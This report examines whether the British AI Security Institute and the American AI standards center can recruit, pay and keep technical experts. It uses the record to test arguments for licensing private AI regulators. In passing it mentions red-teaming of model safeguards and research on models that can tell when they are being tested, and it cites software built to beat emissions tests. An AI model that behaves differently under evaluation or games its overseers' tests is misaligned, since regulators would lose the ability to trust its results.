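# Can governments hire the experts they need to oversee AI? The record of the AI safety institutes

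## The claim that governments cannot get enough AI expertise

To oversee artificial intelligence, governments need people who understand how AI systems work, how to test them and how they fail. Many of those people work for the companies that build the systems. Since 2023 the United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries have set up public bodies, most of them called AI safety or security institutes, to bring some of that expertise into government. The institutes hire machine-learning researchers and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

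The record of the AI safety institutes bears on a dispute about who should regulate AI. Supporters of private regulation often argue that governments lack the necessary technical knowledge and cannot easily acquire it. This claim, the expertise-gap premise, is older than the institutes, so the people who first made it could only predict how government hiring would go.

Advocates of regulatory markets rely on this claim more than anyone else does. In a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators and requires AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have developed the idea for AI since 2019. In the version that *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes, the government first sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving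 cars. Firms and nonprofits then apply for licences and must show that their methods achieve those outcomes. An AI company must sign up with a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and may switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, since the government fixes the outcome for all of them, and a regulator that fails the government's audits can lose its licence. Regulatory markets differ from self-regulation, in which an industry oversees itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported a plan for self-regulation, under which the White House may let AI industry leaders set up their own organisation.

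### Hadfield and Clark's argument

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020), first circulated in December 2019, begins with the gap in funding. Clark and Hadfield argue that working out how to control AI is a technical problem comparable to building it. Private investors pay for the building, including top engineers' salaries, computers and experiments, while work on regulatory design happens mostly in the public sector, on public budgets. As a rough measure of the imbalance, they compare the US National Science Foundation's entire 2017 spending, about $6 billion, with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and development in its 2017 fiscal year. The comparison shows how much more one company could spend on research than a large public funder, but not how much a regulator would need to spend, which could be far less than the cost of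 building the technology.

They also write that the incentives to join public agencies are "muted", that most staff are trained in the humanities and social sciences, and that "few with technical expertise come on board". Their example is the US road safety agency's work on rules for self-driving vehicles. They cite no figures for vacancies, pay or staff backgrounds, so the passage is best read as an informed impression of American agencies in 2019. They conclude that agencies fall back on written rules, inspections and prosecutions, although overseeing AI will almost certainly require AI tools. A company that outspends its regulator can also spend money on beating the regulator's tests, as carmakers did with software that recognised an emissions test and adjusted the car's performance to pass it.

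The paper says that much of the expertise is in AI research labs, nearly all of them owned by corporations. Its proposed remedy, a market for regulation, would give researchers a reason to leave and found regulatory companies, much as engineers leave large firms for start-ups. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and the paper suggests that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could make such a move. He knows the labs from the inside and has a stake in who regulates them, because Anthropic, which he later co-founded, would have to buy oversight in a regulatory market that covered frontier developers.

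The version in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, dated Winter 2026, recasts the problem as two deficits. Hadfield and Clark use "technical deficit" to mean a lack of detail about how AI systems must perform to comply. They contrast AI rules with Canada's rules for soft toys. A toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written an equivalent test for "fair", "explainable" or "robust" AI. The European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) call for developers to identify and manage risks, but neither specifies how to measure a risk or how much of it is acceptable.

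Governments have hoped that private standards bodies would supply the missing detail, but this produces what Hadfield and Clark call a "democratic deficit". The International Organization for Standardization writes its standards in committees made up mainly of engineers, most of whom work for companies that will adopt the standards. This does no harm when the subject is technical, such as the dimensions of screw threads. But whether an algorithm discriminates unlawfully is a political and legal question, they argue, and a committee of engineers is not accountable to voters. The committees have also so far failed to supply the detail. Under the organisation's management standard for AI, a business sets its own objectives for matters such as fairness and then documents how it pursues them.

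A technical deficit is not the same as a shortage of technical staff. An agency full of excellent engineers would still have a technical deficit if it published no testable requirements, and one with few engineers could in principle borrow good requirements from elsewhere. Hadfield and Clark discuss staffing separately and briefly. They describe the difficulty of recruiting top engineers into government as "widely seen as an obstacle to effective AI regulation", citing a law article from 2017, six years before the first AI safety institute opened. But they argue that even if governments could compete for such engineers, public employees would lack the incentives and support to invent new regulatory technology, which is "just not what the public sector is good at".

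If public bodies have recruited capable researchers, recruitment is less of an obstacle, but answering the argument about incentives also requires evidence that public employees invent things. Hadfield and Clark's examples of such inventions include automated audits of a bank's transactions and machine-learning tools that search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. A fair test of the incentive argument is therefore whether government researchers have built testing tools that people outside government choose to use.

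Hadfield and Clark's own scheme also needs government experts, because somebody has to judge whether a private regulator's methods work. In their example, the state licenses companies to test whether terrorists could use frontier models to make biological weapons. An expert group would decide what counts as "high confidence" that a model is safe in this respect, examine each applicant, and re-examine licensees as methods changed. Hadfield and Clark concede that a regulatory market might ease the problem of recruiting experts into government but would not remove it. They give two examples to warn against neglecting this supervision. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies worked without formal government oversight of their ratings. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the safety work it had delegated.

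### An absolute claim and a comparative one

People who say governments cannot get enough AI expertise can be making an absolute claim, that states cannot build enough of it at all, or a comparative one, that licensed private regulators would build it better or faster than states would. Evidence that refutes the absolute claim may not refute the comparative one.

A single public body that hired competent researchers, kept them and tested frontier models to a professional standard would refute the absolute claim, at least as far as testing goes. Public success alone cannot refute the comparative claim, because private regulators might have done better still. Testing that claim requires evidence about private regulators, a sector Hadfield and Clark describe as nascent. The closest existing organisations are outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research, whose services AI developers already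 use. They work without a licence, and no law obliges a developer to submit to them, so their record is an imperfect guide to how licensed regulators would perform.

Hadfield and Clark mostly defend the comparative claim. They come closest to the absolute claim in their 2019 paper, where they call public sector solutions "inevitably limited", though they also encourage agencies to experiment more. In the later article, they say only that the technologies they want are "unlikely to be built in the public sector". The absolute claim would undermine their own proposal. If governments could not acquire enough expertise, they could not tell a competent private regulator from an incompetent one, and a regulatory market would fail along with direct regulation. Anyone who advocates licensing private regulators therefore has to believe that governments can become expert enough to supervise them. The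 remaining dispute is over how much more expertise governments can acquire.

### The British and American institutes

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers and funds outside research. In mid-2026 AISI reported having more than 100 technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build and run evaluations, and funding of £66 million a year. It has no regulatory power, and British law does not oblige companies to submit to its tests or act on its findings, although the Labour government that took office in July 2024 indicated that it wanted to establish the institute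 in law.

Its American counterpart sits inside NIST and has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, after an October 2023 executive order directed NIST to develop benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but his administration kept the body and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name reflects Trump's decision to rename AI itself, which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported on 30 September.

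NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and is supposed to help shield American companies from regulation abroad. It writes no binding rules, and in June 2026 it still had no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described a committee vote in favour of Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put the center into law.

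Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and other countries also have national institutes. The European Union has an AI Office within the European Commission which, unlike the British and American bodies, helps to apply a binding law.

### A supporter of private governance on government hiring

The policy analyst Dean Ball wants private bodies to oversee frontier AI, but he does not base his case on governments being unable to hire enough experts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a public commission license private organisations to certify AI developers and audit them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require them to. In return, the law would protect certified developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models.

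Ball agrees that experts in frontier AI are hard to hire, but he argues that any governance body, public or private, would face this difficulty. He allows that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may make it worse in government. But he notes that the British and American institutes have, "by most accounts, staffed themselves ably" with people willing to put up with those obstacles for the sake of public service. He therefore leaves hiring off his list of problems unique to government. He adds that private bodies would probably draw some of their staff from the frontier AI industry and would need rules against conflicts of interest.

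Ball's concession carries some weight because it goes against his own argument, but it is weak evidence. He gives no headcounts and names none of the accounts he relies on. He was also writing in April 2025, when the institutes were less than two years old, and hiring able people in the early years does not show that they stayed.

He does list three problems. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and he doubts that anyone can govern AI well without using it. Legislatures also underfund bodies they claim to support. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often win support from both parties in Congress, but the bureau has legacy computer systems and too little money. Finally, companies may hesitate to share commercial secrets with a government that could use them in an investigation. AISI is a partial counterexample to this last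 problem. By its own account, it has access to leading models before release and privileged access to how companies develop them. But the companies cooperate voluntarily and AISI cannot punish them, so they might share less with a body that could.

Ball still expects competing private bodies to handle hiring and other challenges better than a single public regulator would. But he has mostly given up the claim that governments cannot get enough experts, and his objection to public regulation has shifted to what governments do with them.

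### What would count as evidence

Ball's list shows that a state can have good researchers and still fail at oversight. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), published on the ABC News site, reported that by November 2026 the US center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. None of this shows that qualified people refuse to work for the government, though someone could cite it all to argue that governments cannot handle AI. The different parts of expertise can fail separately, and each failure leaves different evidence.

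| Part of expertise | Would support the premise | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting people | Technical posts stay empty, or go to applicants who have never built or tested advanced models | Researchers with that experience apply and accept, soon enough to matter |
| Paying them | Good candidates refuse over salary, and pay rules leave managers nothing more to offer | Governments find lawful ways to pay more, or good candidates accept less than companies offer |
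| Keeping them | Staff leave for AI companies faster than the body can replace them | Teams stay together through several generations of models and train successors |
| Giving them models to test | Companies withhold unreleased models, or allow too little time for serious work | Companies repeatedly provide models before release, and testers find faults the developers had missed |
| Funding them | Budgets cannot cover staff and computing, or collapse when governments change | Money is adequate and survives a change of government |
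| Turning findings into rules | Test results stay in reports while officials go on writing requirements nobody can measure | Officials convert results into measurable requirements and revise them as models change |

Recruitment, pay and retention bear most directly on the premise as Clark and Hadfield first put it, since they concern whether technically able people will work for the state. They should be assessed separately because success at one can hide failure at another. A body might attract distinguished researchers who, out of public spirit, work for a year or two at salaries they would not accept for a decade. Its hiring figures would look excellent, but it would lose expertise every couple of years as they left. Flexible pay may speed up recruitment but do nothing to keep staff who leave because they want to build models rather than test them.

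Access to models depends more on law than on expertise. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its public release, now rests on voluntary agreements in both Britain and the United States, so a company can refuse even highly skilled testers. Private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's market would have better access because the state would force companies to sign a contract with one. A legislature willing to pass such a law could give a public tester the same right of access. Poor access under voluntary agreements is therefore weak evidence for the comparative claim. One of Clark and Hadfield's arguments survives this objection. They argue that companies may share data more readily with a private regulator, under contract and intellectual property law, because they fear that governments will misuse it.

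Funding lies somewhere between the two. A government that spends too little on its testers has made a political choice, and a larger budget might close the gap. But if legislatures choose badly every time, as Ball suspects, the practical result is the same as an inability to build expertise. Private regulators would have an advantage here because their income would come from the companies they oversee, so they would depend less on taxes. However, Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that overseeing the private regulators would itself take robust public funding, and that no market design can give a government the will to regulate.

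How much expertise a government needs also depends on the job. Testing whether a handful of frontier models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may take a hundred specialists. Overseeing AI across hospitals, banks and road transport would take many more, and they would need to know those fields as well as machine learning. The institutes' record is mainly evidence about testing frontier models. It also includes at least one public invention relevant to the incentive argument, since AISI has released its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

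Turning findings into rules is the hardest part to judge from the British and American record, because neither institute has the authority to make rules. Hadfield and Clark's survey describes one relevant case from China, where a technical committee under the national standards administration turned the 2023 regulation on generative AI into numerical requirements. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A state-authorised body can evidently write testable requirements for AI, in this case within about a year. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect on the quality and cost of the systems remains unknown. A refusal rate is also far easier to specify than fairness or resistance to misuse.

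## Recruiting researchers under civil service rules

Unlike an AI company, a British government department normally cannot simply call a researcher it admires, negotiate a package and make an offer. Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires departments to choose new civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets this duty and audits how departments carry it out.

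The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) define each part of the duty. Merit means the job goes to the best available person, judged against published criteria. Fairness means candidates are assessed without bias. Openness means the department advertises the job publicly and lets anyone apply. A panel of at least two people ranks the suitable candidates, and the department must make its first offer to whoever comes top. If it wants to pay more than 20 per cent above the advertised salary, it must ask the Commission first, because the higher figure might have attracted a stronger field. Britain has recruited officials on this basis since the Northcote-Trevelyan report of the 1850s. The rules protect the civil service from patronage, but they also take time to follow.

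The National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) put the average time to hire across departments at 100 calendar days from the job advert. Gould's parliamentary answer for the Cabinet Office, *Civil Servants* (2024), gave lower figures for recruitment that finished between April and June 2024. The median ranged from 25 to 69 days across 17 Whitehall departments for most grades, and from 20 to 70 days for senior posts. AI specialists expect much faster hiring. Employers in their field normally take one week from application to onboarding, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

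On those figures, even the quickest department took nearly three times as long as an AI company. The true gap may be smaller, because the audit office starts its count before anyone has applied and the Commission gives no source for the one-week norm. The norm is also hard to reconcile with AISI's selection process. Its *Careers* page lists a CV and a short statement for technical applicants, followed by one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. The Commission does not report how long AISI now takes to hire someone, the figure that would best show whether the new rules worked.

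### Class approvals

Section 12 of the 2010 Act allows the Commission to make exceptions to open competition if it is satisfied that the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission has created ten, and two suit a body like AISI. Exception 1 covers temporary appointments where the work is too urgent or brief for a full competition. Exception 4 covers people with highly specialist skills that are not readily available in the civil service. Both let a department appoint someone for up to two years.

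Departments can apply many exceptions without asking the Commission. But they need its prior approval to appoint anyone by exception at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, the grade of a director, or at any grade if the salary is that high. In March 2018 the salary threshold was £88,000, so a software engineer who managed nobody could need the same approval as the head of a large directorate. A body that wanted to hire many well-paid engineers quickly had to apply separately for each one.

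AISI took the problem to the Commission in 2024. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued in the business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the roles required AI skills DSIT could not find across government. DSIT thereby conceded part of the expertise-gap premise and used the shortage as its legal ground for recruiting specialists faster.

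The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals", which let a department make a set number of exceptional appointments of a defined kind before it knows whom it will appoint. A "bulk approval", by contrast, covers a group of named people. Under the Commission's conditions, which it calls guardrails, AISI could use the approvals only for certain types of role, had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, and had to report regularly on the appointments it made. The Commission publishes the senior appointments.

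The first approvals covered a small number of people, but the Commission raised DSIT's allowance as AISI improved its processes and reporting. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, credits the arrangement with letting AISI "compete successfully for highly technical, globally sought-after talent". Leung and the Commission both have an interest in calling their scheme a success, but the Commission's records provide a partial check on that claim.

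The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments for April to September 2025. AISI made 15 of them, all for 24 months, including its heads of testing and alignment, a senior research scientist, several software and research engineers, and a chief information security officer. The other 18 were all secondments of people on loan from outside employers, such as academics at the Foreign Office and lawyers at the competition regulator, so AISI was the only body on the list that used these approvals to make temporary appointments of its own. Fifteen is a substantial number for an organisation with a little over 100 technical staff, though a few of the posts are not research or engineering jobs. The true total may be higher, because the list leaves out appointments below the salary threshold and people whose names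 the Commission has withheld.

AISI also recruits through the ordinary civil service process. In an advert reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, AISI promises selection on merit by fair and open competition. Class approvals gave managers a second route, and the published figures do not show what share of its researchers AISI hired through each route.

The Commission says it has since extended the approach to other organisations, but does not name them. The Civil Service Commission (2025) counted ten class approvals across government in its annual report for 2024–25. One allowed the Ministry of Defence to bring Australian personnel into Britain's nuclear submarine programme, and another let the government's central digital office borrow data specialists from outside employers.

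The Commission grants these approvals to departments. In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government was disbanding AISI's department, DSIT, and moving its work into a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that a reorganisation of this kind takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. If AISI moves to another department, that department will need an equivalent arrangement with the Commission.

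### Who joined AISI

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which advertised individual posts in 2023. Computer Weekly described one for a senior software engineer, who would build tools for the team when no ready-made software was good enough. In early 2024 the UK government announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as the institute's third research director. Irving had led AI safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Gal was an associate professor working on machine learning.

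In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and said it was "scaling quickly". *Director AISI*, a 2026 job advert, put the whole organisation at about 200 people, so researchers and engineers make up at least half of it. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), says the team grew during the year but gives no headcount. Without yearly figures, it is impossible to tell when the growth happened or how much of it resulted from class approvals.

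The backgrounds of the leaders are easier to establish than those of the staff. Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff come from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs, which could mean mostly senior people from AI companies or mostly recent graduates. One team leader's career suggests a mixture. Xander Davies heads AISI's red-teaming group, which attacks the safeguards of frontier models to find their weaknesses, according to a profile by MATS, a research training programme. He is also a doctoral student at Oxford, supervised by Gal. AISI's early senior appointments may therefore have helped it reach younger researchers, who would have known the directors' work and in some cases the directors themselves.

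Those early appointments may also have solved another problem, that an organisation needs some experts before it can recognise others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report on bringing technical talent into the US government during a crisis, notes that public hiring managers often know too little about the field to recruit and assess specialists quickly. Irving accepted a job at AISI in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024, so the institute had someone experienced in judging AI safety researchers about five months after it opened.

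Irving, who left in 2026, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* as outgoing chief scientist that friction with the rest of government has in many ways declined, because officials grant more freedom to a team that has used its freedom well. He is most eager to find experienced people who could direct a research programme, and invites them to "come and do my job". Joseph Bloom, who leads a team at AISI and was also recruiting in 2026, wrote in an online exchange in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that the more senior AISI's staff are, the more likely it is that they could be working at a frontier lab and have chosen not to.

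Both men were trying to attract applicants, so they had reason to be upbeat. Still, neither complains that civil service procedure keeps good people out, and Irving's appeal suggests that research directors are now the scarcest recruits. Few people have led a large research programme on frontier AI, and faster hiring rules cannot increase their number.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not publish a vacancy rate, which would be better evidence than its staff's impressions. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert for researchers and engineers was open until 30 September 2026. In November AISI's careers page listed no open technical roles. AISI may have filled its posts, or it may have been between recruitment rounds.

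### The American route

US federal agencies usually rank job applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip both steps when there is a severe shortage of candidates. The US center has used it for research posts. An advert for its Frontier Assessment team, published under the center's earlier name of CAISI, says the authority applies to "occupations for which NIST has a severe shortage of candidates". The human resources office forwards every applicant who meets the minimum qualifications to the selecting official, who can choose among them. Some federal employees who have lost their jobs still receive priority if they score at least 85 in an assessment.

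The phrase "severe shortage" is some evidence that the government has trouble finding AI experts, but NIST also has good reason to invoke it because such a shortage is the legal condition for using the faster hiring procedure. The advert classifies the job as information technology, a much broader occupation than frontier AI research. A shortage of candidates for an occupation also does not show that this particular center failed to attract any.

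Direct-hire authority left much of the older federal process in place. Applicants must show experience in four general competencies, including customer service. Résumés are limited to two pages, and assessors ignore anything beyond that. Education does not count towards the minimum qualifications, so a doctorate in machine learning is not enough without relevant experience. The required experience is well matched to the work. Under a second CAISI advert, for the team that studies the security of AI agents, applicants can meet the requirement with a year spent building systems that train or evaluate AI models, researching attacks against machine learning, or working on cybersecurity threats.

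New staff may have to serve a one-year trial period. Their employment then ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. The center can extend an appointment to a maximum of four years without another competition, whereas AISI's exceptional appointments start at two years. Someone leaving a secure job at an AI company might find either offer unattractive, but a researcher who wants a few years of public service might not mind.

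The center's location is an advantage because researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can join the government without leaving San Francisco. Its December 2025 call for recruits, also issued under the name CAISI, offered offices in Washington and in downtown San Francisco, where both companies have their headquarters. The call was for software engineers, AI researchers, and cybersecurity and biology specialists, and it included guest researcher arrangements as an alternative to federal employment. It gave no staff numbers, and the center stopped hiring in 2026, so the American record shows more about how a government can recruit researchers than about how many it can hire.

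### Nationality and security clearance

AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's usual nationality requirements, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, settled status under the EU scheme or indefinite leave to remain in Britain. The looser rule for technical staff matters because AISI recruits from an international field in which many leading employers are American.

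The United States is much stricter. Under an executive order from 1976, federal agencies generally reserve jobs in the competitive civil service for American citizens and nationals. Direct-hire authority lets agencies skip ranking candidates but does not lift this restriction. AI companies in San Francisco can hire foreign staff, so the center's office there is close to many researchers it cannot ordinarily employ.

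Security vetting narrows Britain's advantage. Not every AISI role requires it. The two lower levels, the Counter Terrorist Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. AISI can sponsor a visa for an Indian researcher in California and put them to work on an unclassified project, but they may have to wait two years for a role that needs Security Clearance. The job advert that IT Jobs Watch reproduced required Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting if necessary, so the restriction affects research posts as well as administrative ones.

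This limits government expertise in cyber and biological weapons, where evaluators may need classified information to judge how dangerous a model's answers are. Private regulators would face the same limit if their evaluators needed the same secrets, because the state would have to vet them too. They would have more freedom to hire for unclassified work, especially in the United States, where a private firm can employ foreign researchers whom the center ordinarily cannot.

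### Could a large regulator use the same exception?

Class approvals let AISI hire well-paid specialists, up to its allowance, without running a full competition or seeking separate permission for each one, but the jobs were still temporary. The Commission must approve any extension beyond two years, and it usually does. Of 49 requests to extend senior or highly paid appointments across government in 2024–25, it approved 41 as submitted and six in part. But under the 2018 principles, departments can make temporary appointments under Exception 1 permanent only at the most junior grades. A researcher who wants a permanent post has to win an open competition for it, even after two years in the job.

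A unit of 100 specialists in a fast-moving field can manage with repeated two-year terms. A regulator that inspected companies, wrote detailed rules and defended its decisions in court would need people who stayed longer. It would also struggle to qualify for Exception 1, because its core work would be permanent and its managers could not keep describing it as urgent. Exception 4 does not depend on urgency alone, but it has the same two-year limit.

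The number of appointments would be a smaller problem. Departments appointed 4,498 people by exception in 2024–25, about 7 per cent of all civil service recruits. A new regulator that hired 300 specialists this way in a year would raise that total by less than 7 per cent. The Commission has also relaxed its rules on a larger scale before. *Civil service recruitment rules eased to help plug Brexit skills gaps* (Foster, 2017) reported that departments could appoint senior Brexit specialists for up to three years, on salaries of up to £142,000, without open competition. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives the mass recruitment for the Covid-19 Test and Trace scheme as another example of an urgent or temporary need. Section 12 is broad enough for the Commission to write a longer exception for AI specialists if it is satisfied that the civil service needs one.

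Both precedents were responses to temporary pressures, however, and wider use of exceptions carries a political risk. Several appointments by exception attracted attention in the summer of 2024, soon after the change of government, and the Civil Service Commission reviewed how departments were using their powers. The Commission's *Exceptions* page reports that it was largely satisfied, but its annual report adds that departments had not fully justified some appointments. Suspicion of favouritism would do more damage to a regulator than to AISI, which cannot punish anyone. A company facing a fine would have an obvious objection if the officials who investigated it had been hired without open competition.

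A large regulator might not need the exception. The Recruitment Principles prescribe no single selection process and set no minimum period for advertising, and the fastest departments were already filling posts in three to four weeks. That is slower than the one-week norm, but probably fast enough for candidates who want to work in public service and know when to expect a decision. The government could then reserve class approvals for the few posts where a two-week delay would lose the candidate. Parliament could also set up the regulator outside the civil service, as it did with Ofcom, the communications regulator. Section 10 would then not apply to its staff, and the regulator could offer permanent jobs from the start.

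## Pay compared with AI companies

AISI and the US center both pay far less than the leading AI companies. AISI adds a large supplement to normal civil service pay for its technical staff, while the US center mostly stays within ordinary federal pay limits.

### How AISI builds a technical salary

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a technical talent allowance. *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, an AISI recruitment page, explains that the allowance is an ordinary part of pay and that staff can spend it as they like. The split mainly affects pensions, because AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary and nothing on the allowance.

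An AI Security Institute advert with a deadline of 30 September 2026 lists five levels. The pension column below applies the 28.97 per cent rate to each base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
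| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

The allowance makes up between 39 and 50 per cent of the total. AISI justifies it by saying that these jobs need deep expertise in frontier AI and so fall outside the government's pay framework for digital and data staff. It also uses the pay bands for jobs other than research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers them for a management job that does not require a machine-learning background.

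Most researchers probably earn well below the £145,000 maximum. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* to join a team that studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable when the models can tell they are being tested. AISI expected to hire at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for exceptional candidates.

Between its June and September adverts, AISI raised base salaries by 4 to 7 per cent and cut allowances by the same number of pounds, leaving the totals unchanged. A new recruit at Level 4 therefore gained only about £900 a year in pension contributions.

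Salaries at the Alan Turing Institute, a publicly funded research body for data science and AI, show what a British researcher might earn without the allowance. In June 2026 the institute advertised two-year posts for offensive security researchers, who would study how attackers could use AI, at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's Level 4 base salary falls inside that range, so the allowance accounts for nearly all of the difference in pay between the two employers at that level.

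The comparison is inexact because the Turing posts do not require deep machine-learning expertise, and some recruits might have started at Level 3 at AISI. But even the lowest Level 3 salary is £13,535 more than the top of the Turing range. The Turing posts also require eligibility for Developed Vetting, which rules out many recent arrivals in Britain, so the Turing Institute was offering less money to a smaller pool of people. It does pay more for some work, and other research posts on its website offered £78,004 to £89,633.

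### Federal pay limits in the United States

The US center uses NIST's own pay system, and its job adverts place technical staff in the top two of five bands. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) sets these bands at $121,785 to $187,093 and $169,279 to $197,200 for the Washington area. Supervisors have the same $197,200 ceiling, so a researcher at the ceiling cannot raise their salary by managing a team.

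NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered the full range, from $121,785 to $197,200. Two months earlier, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* offered $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist in either Washington or San Francisco. The maximum salary was the same in both cities, even though the best-paying AI companies are around San Francisco.

Agencies can add annual bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with approval from the federal personnel office, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute. The brief puts the limit on salary, awards and bonuses combined at $250,600 a year. Someone at NIST's salary ceiling who received a 25 per cent bonus would earn $246,500. The personnel office can also approve "critical position pay", which lets a particular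 post exceed the overall limit.

NIST also has its own power, under Section 275 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, to appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual rules on hiring and pay, with salaries up to the Vice President's. The posts are for all of NIST, which works on much besides AI, and the power expires in August 2027. The center's adverts for technical staff do not mention this power. Fifteen well-paid experts could lead the center's teams, but they would be far fewer than AISI's technical staff.

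Congress has considered extending this power. A House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give the center 15 such posts of its own. Roll Call reported that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would extend NIST's existing power through 2035, according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki. Cybersecurity Dive described a separate House bill that would also let the center pay experts above the traditional limits.

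### What companies and non-profit evaluators pay

In early 2026 Anthropic was advertising a job in London that closely resembles a research job at AISI. The role was research engineer in alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and it included testing safety techniques by trying to subvert them, as AISI's researchers also do. The base salary was £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares and other benefits. By June, Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed the role at £260,000 to £370,000. Even the bottom of the earlier range is £105,000 more than AISI's highest salary.

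Many AISI candidates could not get this job. Anthropic warned London applicants that it was prioritising growth in its San Francisco teams and might not reply unless they were an unusually strong fit. AISI must therefore compete with the advertised pay for the strongest candidates, but a typical recruit may have a much lower private offer, or none.

Salvador and colleagues say that even the median software engineer in the US AI industry earns more than $500,000. Their source is a page about Anthropic on Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees. Pay totals there normally include shares, so the figure overstates the gap in cash salaries, and one company cannot represent the whole industry. The figure is still a better guide to ordinary researchers' pay than the $1.5 billion package that Meta reportedly offered.

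METR, the non-profit evaluator, has no shares to give its staff but pays salaries close to those of AI companies. On its careers page, it promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". In March 2026, it offered $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud computing (METR, 2026). The job included running METR's installation of Inspect, AISI's free testing software. For a research post, METR offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying exceptional people much more. The bottom of that range is $52,800 above the US center's ceiling.

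### The cost of closing the gap

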